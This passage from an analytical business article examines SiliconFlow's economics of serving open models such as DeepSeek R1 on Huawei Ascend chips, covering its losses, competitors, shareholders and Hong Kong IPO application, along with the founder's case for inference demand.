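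V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs at least two servers. Running it cheaply takes many more, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only eight of them. In a batch of 32 tokens, each expert receives one token on average, and the GPU reads all of that expert's parameters to process it. A batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert an average of 32. The service therefore needs many simultaneous users and enough chips to hold their conversations in memory.

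Yuan calculated the cost, which was high for a company that had earned 7.35 million yuan in 2024. At the rent assumed in the earlier example, 18 yuan per GPU per hour, 20 servers would cost about 2.1 million yuan a month and 80 servers about 8.3 million. SiliconFlow would have to pay this even if no customers came. It chose Huawei's cheaper Ascend chips instead.

On 1 February 2025 SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud launched DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on Ascend. R1, released in January, is the same size as V3 but works through a problem in writing before it answers. Demand for the two models had overwhelmed some other services, according to Bamboo Works, and the launch made SiliconFlow widely known.

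### Running R1 on 384 Huawei chips

In June 2025 engineers from the two companies described a system for serving R1 on CloudMatrix384, a Huawei machine that links 384 Ascend 910 chips through a very fast network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has 46 authors, ten of them from SiliconFlow, including its chief technology officer, Liu Juncheng, but not Yuan.

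The system divides the chips and memory into three pools. One processes prompts, one generates answers, and one stores the KV cache, the saved results that let the model continue a conversation without reprocessing it. In some earlier systems, the scheduler had to send a follow-up question to the chips that held the saved results for that conversation, even if they were busy. On CloudMatrix384, any chip can fetch those results from the shared pool at the same speed, so the scheduler can use any free chip.

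The engineers also spread the experts as widely as possible. Each Ascend 910 consists of two processors, or dies, in one package, and the system can use 320 dies to generate answers, with one expert on each, so that no die has to work through several experts in turn. This creates a lot of traffic, because every token has to travel to its eight experts and the results have to come back, layer after layer. The fast network keeps the resulting delay small. The system also splits each batch in two, so that the chips can process one half while the other half's data is in transit.

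Finally, the engineers converted the model to eight-bit integers, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model's accuracy was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second. In the second stage it generated 1,943 tokens a second, and each user waited less than 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues reduced the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second because each chip could batch fewer users together. At 50 milliseconds per token, a user receives 20 tokens a second, so a chip producing 1,943 serves about 97 users. At 15 milliseconds it serves about eight, and each token takes 3.6 times as much chip time.

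Zuo and colleagues report that both stages processed more tokens per second, relative to the chip's rated computing power, than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This is a good test of software because it shows how much of the hardware's capacity the programmers used. It doesn't show that tokens are cheaper to produce on Ascend, because their cost also depends on chip prices and electricity use. The companies that sell the hardware and the service also ran the tests themselves. Still, the paper is the best public evidence that SiliconFlow's engineers can do difficult work on Chinese chips, although most of its authors are from Huawei.

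### More users, larger losses

SiliconFlow's user numbers rose sharply in 2025. Its token traffic grew more slowly at first and then more than tripled in four months, according to the figures that 智东西 takes from the prospectus:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 127,100 | 9.20 million | 10.28 million |
| Average tokens per day in that month | 47.8 billion | 163.1 billion | 578.5 billion |

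The platform processed 1.07 trillion tokens on its busiest day up to April 2026. By June it offered more than 170 models and had served over 13,000 business customers.

Revenue in 2025 was 55.33 million yuan, seven and a half times the 2024 figure but still small for a service with nine million registered users. The cloud business brought in 29.3 million yuan and on-premises installations 26.1 million. The token service had 716,000 customers that year, so even if they accounted for all the cloud revenue, they spent at most about 41 yuan each on average. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 435 yuan.

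The company's spending looks like this when set against its revenue:

| 2025 | Million yuan | Per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 68.6 | 1.24 |
| Sales and marketing | 83.7 | 1.51 |
| Research and development | 209 | 3.78 |
| Administration | 21.8 | 0.39 |

The first row is the most worrying for the business model. Cost of sales, which covers only what SiliconFlow spends directly on providing its services, was 68.63 million yuan, against revenue of 55.33 million. The company therefore lost 24 fen on every yuan of sales before it paid for research, marketing or offices. In 2024 it made a gross profit of 39 fen per yuan.

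经济参考报 reported in *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026) that rented computing power cost SiliconFlow 59.6 million yuan, or 86.9 per cent of its cost of sales. The newspaper says the company spent 1.24 yuan for each yuan of tokens it sold, but that figure covers the whole company, and almost half its revenue came from software running on customers' own machines. If all the rented computing power served the cloud business, it cost about 2.04 yuan for every yuan of cloud revenue, so selling tokens probably lost much more per yuan of revenue than the company-wide figure suggests.

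SiliconFlow also increased its losses by giving users free vouchers to spend on tokens. The vouchers cost 54.2 million yuan in 2025, nearly as much as the company's entire revenue. When someone uses a voucher, the company earns nothing but still pays for the chips. It books this expense under marketing, as a way of attracting early users, so it is not included in the 1.24 yuan. Including it would raise the figure to 2.22 yuan.

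This accounting is reasonable if the users stay and start paying. The token service had 643,000 customers in the first four months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Traffic grew far faster than registrations, so existing users were probably using the service more. The prospectus gives no revenue for those months, so it is unclear whether they were also paying more.

SiliconFlow's net loss for 2025 was 345 million yuan, compared with 81.9 million the year before. On its own adjusted measure, which doesn't follow international accounting standards, it lost 187 million. In September 2026 the company said its margins were improving, but the accounts in the prospectus end in December 2025, too early to confirm this.

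In July 2026, 经济参考报 also warned of a cash crisis. SiliconFlow had about 272 million yuan in cash and short-term deposits at the end of 2025 and was using 14.8 million a month, so it had enough for about 18 months. But the company had raised more than 2 billion yuan in June 2026, so it was no longer in immediate danger of running out of money. It still had to show that it could sell tokens for more than they cost.

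### Competitors above and below

SiliconFlow neither develops large models nor makes chips. It depends on model developers continuing to publish their models' parameters, and on customers preferring an intermediary to the developers' own services. Both conditions could change. Bamboo Works notes that DeepSeek reportedly raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which would easily pay for a larger service of its own. Chipmakers could also offer hosted models directly.

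SiliconFlow ranked fourth in China by tokens processed on public clouds in 2025, behind ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu AI Cloud, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Bamboo Works. It was outside the top five by revenue, and its cloud revenue was less than 1 per cent of a market that IDC estimated at 3.07 billion yuan. Its larger rivals can also sell storage, databases and security along with the models, and they already have contracts with many of the companies that SiliconFlow wants as customers.

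SiliconFlow sets itself apart by presenting itself as an open platform tied to no single model or chip. Its prospectus cites a ranking by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that names it China's largest token supplier with an "independent ecosystem". That category excludes its biggest competitors, so the ranking is little evidence of SiliconFlow's strength against them. There is still a real need for such a platform, because a Chinese company may own chips from Nvidia, Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, each with its own software, and adapting every new model to all of them is a lot of work. Bamboo Works expects support for many chips to be less of an advantage abroad, where most customers use Nvidia.

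Selling software to companies with mixed hardware might therefore be a better business than selling tokens, but SiliconFlow's five largest customers provided 45 per cent of its revenue in 2025. One of them paid SiliconFlow 7.1 million yuan to adapt models to the customer's chips, while other parts of the same group sold SiliconFlow 12.6 million yuan of computing power. 经济参考报 lists this overlap among its doubts about SiliconFlow's independence.

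The newspaper is also sceptical of the technology, noting that SiliconFlow had 11 registered patents and 34 applications, while the AI company SenseTime had more than 500 patents when it went public. The comparison is weak because SenseTime was a much older and larger company, and SiliconFlow had only 100 employees at the end of 2025, 67 of them in research and development. Patents are also a poor guide to the quality of inference software, since engineers publish much of it freely.

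A more serious criticism is that SiliconFlow built its inference engine on open-source frameworks. The company calls the engine proprietary in its prospectus, which is compatible with the criticism because it can add its own code to free software. But those additions may lose value each time volunteers and rival companies improve the free software, so SiliconFlow has to keep finding new ones to stay ahead. OneFlow had faced the same difficulty with PyTorch. The work on CloudMatrix384 suggests that SiliconFlow can do this, particularly on Chinese chips that get less attention from open-source developers, but Huawei and its other customers can learn from the same paper.

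### Owners and the listing application

On 30 June 2026, SiliconFlow applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, with Huatai International and Haitong International as sponsors. It applied under Chapter 18C, the rules for specialist technology companies, as a "pre-commercial" company because its revenue was below the threshold for a commercial one.

When SiliconFlow applied to list, Yuan owned 14.35 per cent of the shares directly. Four partnerships that hold shares for employees owned another 30.1 per cent, and together these holdings gave Yuan control of 44.48 per cent of the votes. Alibaba, which had led two of the earlier funding rounds, was the largest institutional shareholder with 7.42 per cent, and Huawei had 4.07 per cent through Hubble. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models that SiliconFlow hosts and runs a competing cloud service, while Huawei makes the chips SiliconFlow uses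 to run DeepSeek's models.

证券时报's *又一家AI“卖铲人”，冲刺IPO* lists several other industrial investors, including the chipmaker Biren, SenseTime and the telecoms company China Unicom. The round that closed in June valued SiliconFlow at 7.74 billion yuan, according to *硅基流动，拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股”，赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收”* (李, 2026). That was about 28 times its valuation in the first round in December 2023 and 140 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were paying for future growth, since the accounts up to that point did not justify the price.

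The company raised more money after it applied to list. In September it announced a Series C round and the second part of its B+ round, bringing its total for 2026 to nearly 2.9 billion yuan. IT之家's *硅基流动完成 B+ 轮二期与 C 轮融资， 2026 年度累计股权融资额近 29 亿元* (2026) names several state-backed investors, including the China Internet Investment Fund and a China Mobile fund. New shares reduce existing shareholders' percentages, so the holdings in the June prospectus are probably out of date.

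Some investors had the right to make SiliconFlow buy back their shares if it did not go public by the end of 2030. At the end of 2025, the company recorded a liability of 498.6 million yuan for these buybacks, 71.9 per cent of its total liabilities. The investors gave up this right the day before SiliconFlow applied to list, but they regain it if the listing fails.

SiliconFlow plans to spend the proceeds on research, rented computing power, sales to large customers and expansion abroad, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港上市获进展 IPO备案申请获接收* (2026). Before listing in Hong Kong, it must complete a filing with China's securities regulator, as mainland companies are required to do. The regulator received the papers on 19 October and listed the filing as "received" on 30 October, meaning only that it had begun processing them.

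On 20 November the regulator asked SiliconFlow to explain how it had set the price for shareholders who joined in the 12 months before the filing, according to 中金在线's *硅基流动拟港股IPO 中国证监会要求补充说明新增股东入股价格定价依据等事项* (2026). Fourteen other companies received requests for further material that week, so the request alone does not indicate trouble. By early December 2026, the regulator had not announced an approval and SiliconFlow had not listed.

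### Yuan's case for inference and open models

Since the DeepSeek boom, Yuan has publicly argued for the market his company works in. In February 2025 he told Caixin that other Chinese AI companies should follow DeepSeek and strengthen inference to offer more powerful applications. He made a broader case on 12 November 2026 at the Caixin Summit, an annual business conference. 新浪科技's *硅基流动创始人袁进辉：推理所需算力没有上限，芯片企业有很大机会* (2026) summarizes the speech.

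Yuan said that computing power was far too scarce, and that inference would need much more of it than training. He said that training a good model takes about 100 trillion tokens, that many companies already use more than that in a day, and that their potential use has no upper limit. He expected demand to keep growing as models moved from conversation to carrying out tasks. He also thought it was no exaggeration to call AI humanity's last technological revolution, because it turns human intelligence into an industrial product.

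The token comparison needs a correction, but it supports his argument for the largest services. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as inference on the same model, because it also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. Training on 100 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as inference on about 300 trillion. A company that processes 100 trillion tokens a day would reach that total in three days, while SiliconFlow, at its April 2026 rate, would need about 17 months.

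The claim that demand has no ceiling is harder to establish. People use more tokens when they are free or sold below cost, and SiliconFlow's growth in 2025 depended partly on both. The demand that matters to its investors is for tokens sold above cost, and the company's accounts did not yet contain much evidence of it.

Yuan also said that chipmakers, especially new ones, would find it easier to enter the inference market than the training market. This is plausible because a training run can tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in one may interrupt the whole job. An inference service can start on a few servers and move requests elsewhere if one fails. Large mixture-of-experts models make entry harder, however. Huawei's results on CloudMatrix384 depended on a special network linking hundreds of chips, which a small chipmaker would struggle to build.

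Yuan acknowledged that Chinese open models were still catching up with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. He recommended open models for tasks where they were already good enough, such as writing, translation and programming, because they cost less and let users keep control of their data. A company that runs an open model on its own servers does keep its data in-house, but one that uses SiliconFlow's token service sends its prompts to SiliconFlow.

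Each of these arguments also favours Yuan's business. SiliconFlow sells inference on open models. More chipmakers would lower its largest expense and increase the need for software that works across different chips. Two of its shareholders, Huawei and Biren, make chips.
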